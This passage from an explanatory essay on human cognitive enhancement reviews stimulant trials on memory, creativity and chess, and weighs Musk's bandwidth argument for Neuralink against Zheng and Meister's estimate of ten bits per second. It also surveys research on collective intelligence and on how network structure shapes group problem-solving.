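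The exam had separate parts for memory and for something closer to understanding, each worth 24 points. For one factual question, students had to recall when German submarines had reached American coastal waters. For one inference question, they had to work out from their reading what the first Norse person to arrive in Finland had probably done for a living.

| Average score | Placebo both days | Drug before studying | Drug before exam |
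|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 13.1 | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| Inference, multiple choice | 13.5 | 12.7 | 13.5 |
| Inference, written answers | 11.2 | 11.9 | 12.8 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, but with about 25 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The students who took the drug before studying scored 1.7 points higher on facts than the placebo group, with a margin of error of about two points. The results are therefore compatible with a useful gain in factual memory or with none. On the multiple-choice inference questions, scores were no higher with the drug than with the placebo.

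### Uses for a brick

Psychologists usually test creativity with two kinds of short task. In a divergent task, a person gives many answers to an open question, such as how a brick could be used. In a convergent task, the person searches widely for a single answer, such as the word that goes with "apple", "cone" and "tree" ("pine"). *Dopaminergic and Noradrenergic Contributions to Divergent and Convergent Creativity Task Performance* (Beversdorf, 2025) reviews studies of how brain chemistry affects performance on both kinds of task.

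Higher dopamine activity tended to go with better divergent thinking, though the results were mixed. Convergent thinking tended to improve when noradrenaline activity was lower. For example, propranolol, which blocks some of noradrenaline's effects, helped people solve anagrams in several studies, especially under stress. Stimulants increase the activity of both chemicals, so they might improve divergent thinking but impair convergent thinking.

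In practice, stimulants have had little consistent effect on creative thinking in healthy people. *Methylphenidate does not affect convergent and divergent creative processes in healthy adults* (Baas, Boot and colleagues, 2020) states its result in the title. *When we enhance cognition with Adderall, do we sacrifice creativity?* (Farah, Haimm and colleagues, 2009) found no change in divergent thinking. According to Beversdorf's summary of that study, Adderall helped weaker performers find shapes hidden in larger figures but made stronger performers worse at word problems like the one about "pine". This resembles the pattern in the knapsack trial. Results in people with ADHD are mixed. Of the seven studies that Beversdorf lists, three found better divergent thinking on stimulants, two found it worse on at least one measure, and two found no change.

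*Methylphenidate undermines or enhances divergent creativity depending on baseline dopamine synthesis capacity* (Sayalı, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger trial, which gave methylphenidate to 90 healthy people and again found no overall effect on either kind of task. A further analysis suggested that the drug made answers less varied in people whose brains produce dopamine slowly and more varied in those whose brains produce it quickly.

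The evidence therefore gives little support to either the fear that stimulants destroy creativity or the hope that they increase it. But creativity tests, such as thinking of uses for a brick, are very different from bringing two fields of research together. They take minutes, and the convergent ones have an answer that the tester already knows. A drug could leave test scores unchanged and still affect whether a scientist notices, over several years, that two problems are the same.

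### Better chess, for players with enough time

The most favourable evidence comes from chess. Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017), in *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, recruited 39 male players and matched each against a computer program set to his strength. On four days, each player received methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo and played twenty games, with 15 minutes per game for his moves.

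Players took longer to think on all three drugs. Learning & the Brain's *This is Your Chess on Ritalin* gives the averages as 9 minutes 13 seconds a game on the drugs and 7 minutes 17 seconds on the placebo. Players on the drugs also ran out of time more often, which loses the game. Across all 3,059 games, the drugs made no difference to the results. When the researchers excluded the 183 games lost on time, players scored significantly better on methylphenidate and modafinil than on the placebo. ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from the society whose journal published the trial, compares the gain to playing white, and so moving first, in every game.

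Leaving out the games lost on time is risky because the drugs helped to cause those losses. Suppose a player wins 50 games out of 100 on a placebo and 50 out of 100 on a drug, with no draws, but loses 2 games on time on the placebo and 10 on the drug. Without the games lost on time, his record is 50 out of 98 (51%) on the placebo and 50 out of 90 (56%) on the drug. He appears to play better on the drug although he has won the same number of games. But if players had good positions in many of the games they lost on time, they really were choosing better moves, and a longer time limit would have shown it. McClain (2017), in *Proven*, reports that Klaus Lieb, one of the study's main authors, considered the short games a flaw and wanted other researchers to repeat the trial with longer ones.

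Even if the gain is real, the researchers attributed it to longer thinking rather than to better thinking in each minute. In a passage that McClain quotes, they concluded that the drugs made players more able or willing to spend time on a decision and so to calculate more thoroughly. Mihailov and Savulescu (2018), in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, add that the players were amateurs. Teachers tell beginners to stop and think before they move, and a drug that has the same effect may do nothing for a professional who already knows when to spend half an hour on a position.

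This may be why extra time seems to have helped in chess but not with the knapsack problem. An amateur in a quick game often moves too soon, and another minute of calculation can reveal a blunder. The people solving the knapsack problem were probably already working longer than was useful. The high scorers in Schirner and colleagues' study also took longer over hard puzzles, but the drug trials suggest that extra time only partly explains their success, because people also need a good method for using it.

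### What better focus may cost

*The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* (Colzato, Hommel and Beste, 2020) argues that some losses are unavoidable because functions compete for the brain's limited capacity, so improving one will usually weaken another. Its main example is the balance between persistence and flexibility. The better someone concentrates on a task, the more likely they are to ignore a detail that seems irrelevant but points to a better approach. Methylphenidate seems to make it easier to hold an idea steady and harder to update it, though what a person has learned beforehand can reverse the effect.

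The clearest case they describe involves weak electric currents applied through the scalp rather than drugs. Stimulating one area of the brain helped people learn new numerical material but made them less automatic in using it, while stimulating a different area did the opposite. Researchers who tested only the ability that improved would have missed the decline in the other.

A trade-off between focus and flexibility matters a great deal because recasting a problem often depends on noticing something that seemed irrelevant. But Colzato and colleagues go too far in suggesting that gains and losses may always cancel out. In Kay and colleagues' data, children who slept longer had better grades, scored higher on a set of cognitive tests and gave more correct answers in a memory task. A limit on total capacity forces a trade-off only when the brain is already using all of that capacity well.

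Colzato and colleagues also argue that performance is usually best at a medium level of a chemical such as dopamine. A drug that raises the level should then improve performance in people who start low and worsen it in people who start high. This fits the finding that weaker performers often gain more from stimulants. It fits less well with the trial by Sayalı and colleagues, in which methylphenidate reduced the variety of answers in people with low dopamine production and increased it in people with high production. The theory might still be right, because the level of dopamine at any moment is different from the rate at which the brain makes it, but we can't yet use it to predict whether a pill will help a particular person.

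Stimulants may also make people worse at judging their own performance. Colzato and colleagues report that modafinil helps sleep-deprived people keep up their performance but leads them to overrate it. A medical review, *Sleep deprivation* (2026), warns that repeated doses could lead to overconfidence, though it also cites evidence that modafinil improved sleep-deprived pilots' judgement of risk. Kay and colleagues cite research in which strong performers did no better on stimulants but believed that they had. A student who feels sharper may check their work less, or put off sleep that would have helped more.

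### Longer use and better judgement

Nearly all the trials in healthy people gave single doses to small groups, mostly of young adults, so we can learn little from them about older people or daily use over a year. Short trials could also miss the main benefit of extra effort. Sambeth and colleagues gave every student the same 35 minutes with the texts, so nobody could use extra persistence to study for longer. Over a whole term, a student who finds a dull subject more bearable might read twice as much, learn new methods and understand things they couldn't before. Extra effort would then lead indirectly to a qualitative gain, as speed could for a mind that uses the time to learn. But the same student might also sleep less and lose much of the benefit. Only a long trial could show which effect is larger, and it would have to expose healthy people to drugs that can raise blood pressure and cause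 dependence.

None of these trials measured wisdom, but an experiment by Kappes and colleagues came closest. They asked 151 healthy adults to roll a die 25 times in private and report the results. Half of the possible numbers earned £1, so anyone could make money by lying. The researchers could not tell whether any individual had lied, but a group that reported many more than 50% winning rolls must have included some liars. People who had taken methylphenidate reported their rolls more honestly than those who had taken a placebo, and changes in mood or attention did not explain the difference.

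This is a change in conduct, which the knapsack and chess trials could not have detected. It contradicts the idea that a stimulant affects only how hard people work. But the participants already knew which report was honest, and they did not have to weigh honesty against another value, such as loyalty to a colleague.

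## Brain implants: a faster link between a person and a computer

A stimulant can help someone work for longer, but they still have to take in information through their senses and communicate by speaking or using their hands. Elon Musk thinks this is too slow for people to keep up with advanced AI. Neuralink, a company he co-founded, makes brain–computer interfaces, devices that record brain activity and turn it into commands for a computer. They currently help people with paralysis, but Musk wants them eventually to give anyone a faster link to a computer.

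### Musk's argument from bandwidth

In a 2024 interview, recorded in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk argued that speech is slow and loses much of what a speaker means, because the speaker has to compress a complicated idea into a few syllables and hope that the listener can rebuild it. He said that people already have a "tertiary layer" of thinking in their phones and laptops, but they communicate with it at a few bits per second, while an AI might communicate at trillions. For the AI, he said, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree". He wants to use implants to speed up this communication, and suggested that they might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second in five years. In October 2026 he wrote that their output "will vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years", according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge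 forma* (2026).

Musk also mentioned an argument against his own proposal, that having to compress an idea may force people to work out what is essential in it. He expects people with faster links to become more verbose, much as software became bloated once computers had plenty of memory. He would still choose the faster link. But if Neil Lawrence is right that the narrow channel made people build deep internal models, a person who never has to compress an idea might understand it less well.

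### Ten bits per second

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one thing from 2²⁰, or about a million. If someone takes a few seconds to think of the thing, they have made a 20-bit choice at 10 bits per second or less.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, applied the same measure to many human activities. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters per word, that is ten characters a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits, but English is very predictable. The *u* after a *q* tells the reader almost nothing. Allowing for this, the average is about one bit per character, so the typist's rate is

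2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

In other words, the typist chooses among about 1,000 possible strings of letters each second, as Meister told The Transmitter. Small differences in how hard the typist strikes the keys don't count, because they don't change the text. Speech at 160 words a minute comes to about 13 bits per second.

Musk could reply that fingers and tongues are the problem. To answer this, Zheng and Meister use blindfolded speedcubing, which separates taking in information from acting on it. The competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A recent record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits per second, and then solved it in a little over seven seconds. If slow hands were the main limit, the inspection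 should have been far shorter than the solving.

The senses take in far more. Each of the six million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion. The brain therefore uses roughly one bit in every hundred million to decide what to do. Zheng and Meister can't fully explain why, but they note that the early stages of vision process the whole scene at once, while deliberate thought handles one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

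"The Unbearable Slowness of Being", by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, concludes that a higher-bandwidth link between brain and computer would not speed up thought. It predicts that Elon Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes connected them, so he might as well use a telephone. Zheng and Meister think people feel they have far more to say than they can express because they could have any of about 1,000 thoughts in the next second, and mistake this for having them all at once. They call this the "Musk illusion".

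The figure of ten bits per second is only a rough average. Zheng and Meister list rates from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Their list also includes an estimate of 39 for speech, three times the one above. The spread barely affects the argument, because even 50 bits per second is a tiny fraction of a megabit per second.

### What the estimate leaves out

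The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei raised a more basic objection, telling The New York Times (2024) that the estimate ignores the unconscious control of standing and walking. A person crossing rough ground while talking, for example, constantly adjusts dozens of muscles without choosing to. Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski later argued in a published reply that the brain does more than the estimate covers.

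The implant company Paradromics tried to put a number on this. It took 14 groups of joints, gave each ten possible positions, and sampled them ten times a second:

14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s

This figure is too high for the same reason that 4.7 bits per letter is. A knee's position is easy to predict from where it was a tenth of a second earlier, so each new sample adds much less information than the formula assumes. But the true figure could still be well above ten.

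Sauerbrei's objection is right about the brain as a whole, but it gives little support to Musk's proposal. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that he called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", and explaining an idea to a computer is a conscious task. Musk's argument depends on people forming thoughts much faster than they can say them. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that existing measurements can't rule this out, because they were all taken from people acting through their ordinary bodies. The speedcubing result is evidence against this possibility, though the competitor also had to memorise the cube, which may have slowed the inspection.

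Musk's own estimate also gives a reason to doubt that a slow output channel holds people back. He calculated that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day. If people can manage ten bits per second, they leave most of their present capacity unused.

Serruya, in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, compares people with bonobos, whose eyes, ears and limbs carry about as much information as ours. Bonobos can't do geometry, so a higher-bandwidth connection to the world isn't what lets people do it. Such a connection might still be useful to someone who already has a human brain and a capable AI at the other end, but the comparison makes bandwidth an unlikely source of understanding.

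### The best results so far

For people who have lost the ability to speak or move, the problem is how slowly they can communicate, and implants have made communication much faster. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the movements of speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model then finds the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

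Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and communicated almost two million words. He judged 92% of his sentences to be at least mostly correct. He also moved a cursor with it and kept a full-time job.

In October 2026 Neuralink announced a faster result from one person with ALS. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that the participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, and that the company did not say what kind of test it was. The kind of test matters because copying sentences from a screen is easier to score, and perhaps to do, than holding a conversation. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* describes a third system, which decodes attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. Two people used it. According to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed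 to type using their thoughts*, the faster one had a spinal cord injury and could still speak.

The last column below applies Zheng and Meister's method of one bit per character, ignoring errors.

| System | Participant | Words per minute | Word errors | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues, everyday use | Man with ALS | 56 | – | 4.7 |
| Card and colleagues, copying aloud | Same man | 30.6 | Under 1% | 2.6 |
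| Card and colleagues, copying silently | Same man | 49.7 | 3.5% | 4.1 |
| Neuralink, speech | One person with ALS | 75 | 5.8% | 6.3 |
| Imaginary keyboard | Faster of two people | 22 | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| *Ordinary typing* | *Advanced typist* | *120* | – | *10* |

Cursor control through a brain implant has reached the normal range of speed. According to Neuralink's January 2026 figures, reported in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, one of the company's 21 participants exceeded 10 bits per second within a week, while people without paralysis average 8 to 10 with a mouse. Neuralink's target for speech is 140 words a minute, an ordinary conversational speed, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). A megabit per second would be 200,000 words every second, about the length of two novels.

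These results don't show that people can think faster than they speak or type, and they couldn't have, because the devices decode attempts to move the mouth or fingers and so are partly limited by the body's pace. The man in Card and colleagues' study sped up from about 30 words a minute to more than 50 when he stopped trying to make sounds and only moved his face, so the effort of using his voice had been slowing him down. The remaining limit could be in his muscles, the decoder or his thinking.

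Words per minute will also become a less useful measure as language models improve. If an implant user thinks "decline politely" and an AI writes a 200-word email, the output is fast but the person has made only one small choice. El Español reports that Neuralink has already built a way for a participant to call up Musk's AI, Grok, without using hands or voice. A few words can now set an AI agent working for hours, so a slow link between person and computer matters less than it did when Musk first complained about it.

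### From restoring speech to improving thought

The people in these studies already knew what they wanted to say, and the implants restored their ability to say it. This is an enormous benefit, but it doesn't show that an implant would help a healthy person understand more. That needs a separate test, which no one seems to have run. The review *Closed-loop neuromodulation* has a section on improving memory and attention in healthy people, but the methods it describes don't require surgery. Musk himself says that implants for healthy people should wait until thousands of patients have used them safely for years.

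The closest thing to such a test involves memory. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* analyses experiments in which patients with electrodes in their brains studied lists of words. A computer monitored their brain activity for patterns that usually came before forgetting, and stimulated an area on the left side of the brain when it detected one. Patients recalled more words from lists with this stimulation than from lists without any. Earlier work had found that the benefit depended on timing, and that stimulating at random moments did not have the same effect.

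Recalling more words is a gain at the second level, but it falls far short of understanding. Putting whole skills into the brain is even further off. Jiang explains that a pianist's brain activity would be of little use to someone with different hands, because playing depends on years of adjustment between a particular brain and body.

### New operations

The memory experiments nevertheless suggest a better argument for implants than bandwidth, which is that they can add an operation to the brain. The computer's decision to stimulate or not carries at most one bit, but the patients benefited because the device detected a lapse they probably couldn't notice themselves and acted on it within moments. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* describes a more ambitious device, which predicts the signals that one part of the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, should send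 to another, and supplies them by stimulation.

Just as pruning changes a chess program's method rather than its speed, a brain implant might change how a person thinks. Suppose a biologist is puzzling over how a population of cells grows, and an AI recognises that the equations match a known problem in economics. The AI could already show this on a screen if the biologist thought to ask. An implant might detect that the biologist was stuck and offer the comparison at that moment, as memory sometimes does unprompted. If that happened often, people might connect distant ideas they would never have thought to search for.

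Implants might also use the brain's fast, parallel processes, which Sauerbrei says the estimate leaves out. A scatter plot already does this. Someone who reads 500 pairs of numbers aloud will probably miss a curve they would see in a second on a plot of the same numbers. Musk suggests that implants could let people see in infrared or radar, and a sense designed for abstract data might reveal patterns as a scatter plot does.

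Attempts to put images into the nervous system have had discouraging results. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work on eye implants, all the patients remained legally blind, while software that describes a scene in words was practical by 2018. A headset or a well-designed chart might likewise provide most of what an implant could, without surgery.

Jiang points out that a word or preference can be active in the brain even if the person wouldn't endorse it and may be about to reject it. An AI that acted on such signals from an implant would respond sooner, but it would sometimes carry out wishes that the person would have rejected after a moment's thought. If it waited for the person to confirm each wish, it could again act only as fast as the person could deliberate.

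### An experiment that could settle it

People with spinal cord injuries who already have implants and can still speak would be the best volunteers, because they can use both speech and an implant and would need no extra surgery. Each could spend equal time on several unfamiliar subjects with the same AI tutor, using speech and a screen for some and a two-way implant for others. Afterwards, with the AI disconnected, they would answer what-if questions and attempt problems that require combining two of the subjects. The examiners would not know which link a volunteer had used for each subject.

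If Zheng and Meister are right, the two links should produce about the same scores. If the implant did better, the researchers would need to let the volunteers go on using speech and a screen for as long as they liked. If their scores then caught up, the implant would only have produced the same result sooner, but if they never did, the enhancement would be qualitative. The experiment should also include a condition in which the implant delivers the AI's suggestions at random moments, to check whether timing matters as it did for memory.

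Volunteers might also do better only while connected to the computer. The ability would then belong to the person and the machine together, much as the genius in Bostrom's kennel did not belong to the dogs. It could still be very useful, but it would be hard to say that the person understood more, especially if they could not explain the answer once disconnected.

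## Connected groups: when more links help and when they narrow the search

Connecting people to each other is much easier than connecting a brain to a computer. A group whose members share what they know might solve problems that none of them could solve alone, which is the idea behind Bostrom's collective superintelligence. But people who can see each other's answers also copy them, and a group that copies too soon may stop looking for better ones.

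### A general factor for groups

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) applied Spearman's method to groups instead of individuals. In the first study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. The researchers summarised this tendency in a single score called *c*, for collective intelligence.

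Each group then played draughts against a computer. Its result correlated at 0.52 with its *c*, but at only 0.18 with its members' average IQ. A second study gave an architectural design task to 152 groups of two to five people. Performance on this task correlated at 0.33 with IQ among 63 people who worked alone, and at 0.18 with average IQ among the groups. Neither 0.18 correlation was statistically significant, but the first study had only 40 groups, so the true correlation there could have been as high as 0.46.

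Across both studies, *c* had these correlations with features of the group:

| Feature of the group | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
| Average IQ | 0.15 |
| Highest IQ | 0.19 |
| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Unequal speaking turns | −0.41 |

Social sensitivity here means skill at judging people's feelings from photographs of their eyes. Women scored higher on this test, and this difference explained most of the correlation with the share of women. The figure for speaking turns comes from fewer groups, whose members wore badges that recorded who spoke.

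In the first study, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. This sounds like nearly half of what makes a group successful, but the percentage depends partly on how many tasks there are. If *k* tasks all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first factor accounts for a share of

[1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.28 between them, a single factor accounts for 42% of the variation in scores. Five unrelated tasks would give 20%, and ten tasks with a correlation of 0.28 would give 35%. Woolley and colleagues also did a stricter calculation that counts only the variation the tasks share, which gave 31%.

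The score also correlated much more strongly with pattern puzzles (0.86) and a typing task (0.80) than with moral reasoning (0.42) and brainstorming (0.38). A high *c* is therefore better evidence of skill at well-defined problems than at open-ended ones.

### The dispute over *c*

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six samples and concluded that the evidence for collective intelligence was weak. The general factor explained little of the variation on many tasks, and they suspected that even this was inflated. If a few groups make no effort, they will score badly on everything, and all the tasks will seem related. The same can happen if several groups share circumstances, such as meeting in the same noisy room. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data did not support treating effort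 as a statistical artefact. Effort does help groups succeed, but a score that partly measures effort is a poor guide to how well a group thinks.

A much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor, *c*. The way members worked together predicted *c* best, followed by their individual skill and then the make-up of the group.

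Woolley and Malone also co-wrote this analysis. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found in *g versus c* that every attempt to reproduce the factor that involved Woolley or her co-authors succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. On average, *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on other group tasks. In the few samples that had also measured IQ, the members' average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06. But three earlier meta-analyses of group performance had found a correlation of 0.28 for average IQ, which is about as good as *c*.

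The social explanation is also uncertain. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, found no significant relation between collective intelligence and speaking turns, social sensitivity or the share of women. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) notes that many people score near the top of the eyes test, so it may not distinguish well between them.

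Supporters of *c* have since found a more complicated structure in the data from the same 1,356 groups. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) report that three factors beneath the general one, for memory, attention and reasoning, fit the data well. The evidence for *c* is still much weaker than the evidence for *g*. The factor also tends to appear on well-structured tasks but not on ill-structured ones, so we can learn little from it about how groups handle problems that call for wisdom.

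### How a good answer can end a search

Adding links to a group sometimes makes its answers worse, and a score for the whole group can't explain why. *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (David Lazer and Allan Friedman, 2007) proposes an explanation based on a computer simulation. Each simulated person has an answer to a problem and can see the answers of the people they are linked to. If any of these is better than their own, they copy the best one. Otherwise they try a small change to their own answer and keep it if the answer improves.

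The problem has many local best answers, which no small change can improve even though a better answer exists elsewhere. Suppose a design has nine versions, each only slightly different from the next.

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

Ann starts with version 2, Ben with version 1, Cal with version 5 and Dee with version 6. If they can all see one another, Ben, Cal and Dee copy version 2 in the first round, while Ann moves to version 3. In the second round, the others copy version 3. Versions 2 and 4 are worse than version 3, so nobody can improve on it with a small change, and the group is stuck at a quality of 6.

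Now suppose Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee form a chain in that order, and each sees only the people next to them. Cal never has a better answer than Dee, so Dee keeps making small changes and reaches version 9 in the third round. Cal copies it in the fourth round, Ben in the fifth and Ann in the sixth.

| Links | Average quality, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 6 | Best answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
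| Everyone sees everyone | 5.25 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Chain | 4.5 | 6 | 7.25 | 10 | 10 |
| No links | 4.75 | 6.25 | 7 | 7 | 10 |

The fully linked group is ahead after one round but ends up with the worst answer. With no links, Dee still finds version 9, but nobody else learns about it.

Similarly, in Lazer and Friedman's much larger simulation, dense networks improved quickly at first, but sparse ones did better in the end. Sparse links slow the spread of an answer but don't stop it. If Dee had needed several more rounds to get past a quality of 6, version 3 would have reached Dee before then, and Dee would have copied it like everyone else.

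### Taking breaks from one another

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested this idea on people. Groups of three tried to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map, and each person had 17 attempts at the same map. Group members could see each other's routes in every round in some groups, only in every third round in others, and never in the rest.

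| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Average route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 | Good |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | Good |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | Worse |

People with intermittent contact learned from one another without losing the benefits of working separately. Their average routes were about as good as with constant contact, and their best routes were about as good as with no contact. The difference between 48.3% and 44.1% was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that people with occasional contact find the best answer more often than people working alone.

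The person with the best route in a group also improved most after a period apart, even though there was no better route to copy. A route that is worse overall can still be right in a section where the best route is wrong. The others' routes contained more of these useful sections after the group had worked separately. In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, by contrast, people never learn from an inferior answer.

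Bernstein and colleagues also tried giving people a button that reloaded their own best route. This improved the average route but reduced the number of different routes by 20% to 30%. With the button, groups in all three conditions found the shortest route 38% to 39% of the time, so the advantage of intermittent contact disappeared. Being able to reload their best route seems to have narrowed people's search much as constant contact did.

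A test with data scientists gave even clearer evidence against fast communication. In *Network Structure Improves Collective Learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions to build statistical models, in which participants adopted a new solution only if it was better. In every competition, the groups with less efficient networks had better solutions on average and a better top solution.

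### Two lines of discovery

Finding a shorter route improves the result on a set problem. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, designed a task that comes closer to joining separate ideas. Players mixed ingredients three at a time to make a remedy for an imaginary virus. Certain mixtures produced a new ingredient that players could use in better mixtures. Two lines of discovery, A and B, each had three new ingredients, and to make further progress a group had to mix the last ingredients of both lines.

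Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* describes an experiment with 144 students in groups of six. In half the groups, all members saw each other's remedies after each of the 72 trials. The other groups worked as three pairs, and from the halfway point individuals occasionally visited another pair.

Seven of the 12 partly connected groups reached the end of both lines, and all seven went on to combine the two, but none of the 12 fully connected groups reached the end of both. The fully connected groups had scored higher at first, but on average they made their best remedy after only 35 trials. Once a group had developed one line well, starting on the other meant accepting much worse remedies for a while, so people had little reason to do it.

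The five partly connected groups that failed also help explain the result. In three of them, all the pairs happened to follow the same line, so they had nothing to combine. In the other two, the pairs began on different lines but all switched to the leading one after making contact.

The experiment is good evidence that fewer links can help a group combine separate discoveries, but Derex and Boyd designed the task to require this. If the best remedy had been at the end of line A, the fully connected groups might well have found it first. Players could also copy a remedy perfectly and with no penalty. Derex and Boyd acknowledge that small, isolated groups in the real world can lose skills when the people who have them die or leave, so some contact is necessary to preserve what a society knows.

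### When efficient networks win

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, reached the opposite conclusion. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 people searched a map for the most rewarding spot. The map had many local peaks, which should have favoured slow communication, but groups whose networks spread information efficiently did better. Every player had three neighbours, so the networks all had the same number of links but differed in how many steps separated the players.

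The type of problem may explain part of the difference. Derex and Boyd point out that people on Mason and Watts's map could jump to any spot, so a group stuck on a low peak could still escape with one lucky guess. In the remedy game, nobody could guess the final mixture without first discovering its ingredients. Scientific ideas are often more like the remedies. For example, a physicist could not have guessed general relativity before learning about curved geometry.

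The effect of links also depends on how people use them. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found in simulations that efficient networks outperform inefficient ones when people copy the most common answer among their contacts, but do worse when people copy the most successful contact. An answer spreads more slowly when people wait until it is common before copying it, which leaves more time to explore.

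A more important difference is between copying someone's answer and helping them improve it. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) illustrates this with Albert Einstein's 1905 conversation with his friend Michele Besso. Besso, who had no theory of relativity for Einstein to copy, reminded him of Ernst Mach's idea that all measurements are relative, and Einstein solved his problem the next day.

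In Akçakır and colleagues' simulation, 16 people search a landscape with many peaks. Each person's skill reveals some moves that others can't see. People can copy a neighbour by jumping to that neighbour's position if it is better, or collaborate by staying where they are and asking neighbours to suggest moves from their current position. When everyone only copied, a chain did better than a fully connected network, as Lazer and Friedman had found, but when everyone only collaborated, the fully connected network did better because each extra neighbour could suggest moves that nobody else had seen.

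When group members only copied one another, their best answer was worse than the best they found working alone. Groups that only collaborated found a much better best answer, but their weaker members fell behind. A fully connected group could get both a high best score and a high average by collaborating first and copying later. In practice, colleagues might discuss one another's unfinished ideas for a few months before choosing one for everyone to adopt.

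This explanation is plausible, but so far it rests on a simulation. The simulation assigns skills at random, so one person's advice is as likely to help as another's, and asking for advice takes no time or effort. Real experts need time to understand one another before they can give useful advice. Akçakır and colleagues propose an experiment in which people may only copy, to test whether slower networks would then do better.

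More links can also help with one part of a problem and hinder another. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave networks of 16 people a complex problem that required them to gather facts and form theories. In tightly clustered networks, where a person's contacts were also linked to one another, people found more varied facts but proposed less varied theories. A detective squad would want the wider range of facts while collecting evidence, but would need to avoid the narrower range of theories when deciding who did it.

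There is probably no single best amount of connection. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025), another simulation, found that the average member's payoff was highest with an intermediate number of links. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* (2021) found that the best network under some conditions could be the worst under others. In an experiment from September 2026, *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans*, people searched for moving resources in a three-dimensional world. Putting them in groups was not enough to make them collectively intelligent. Their collective intelligence also depended on how they combined their own observations with what others were doing, and especially on whether they selectively followed those who were succeeding.

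### Team size and new ideas in science

Scientists' publications are a better place to look for new integrations than laboratory groups, because scientists choose their own problems and may work on them for years, while laboratory groups spend a few hours on problems chosen for them. *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, 2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014.

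They measured how far each work replaced what came before it. If later authors cite a paper without citing its references, it has apparently made the older work less necessary. If they cite both, it has apparently developed the older work. The disruption index is

D = (x − y) / (x + y + z)

where x is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, y is the number that cite both, and z is the number that cite only the references. If x is 60, y is 20 and z is 20, then D is 0.4. The highest possible score is 1 and the lowest is −1.

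Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. It also fell when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, so the decline was not simply due to more original people preferring small teams. Small teams also drew more on older and less popular work, while large teams tended to build on recent successes.

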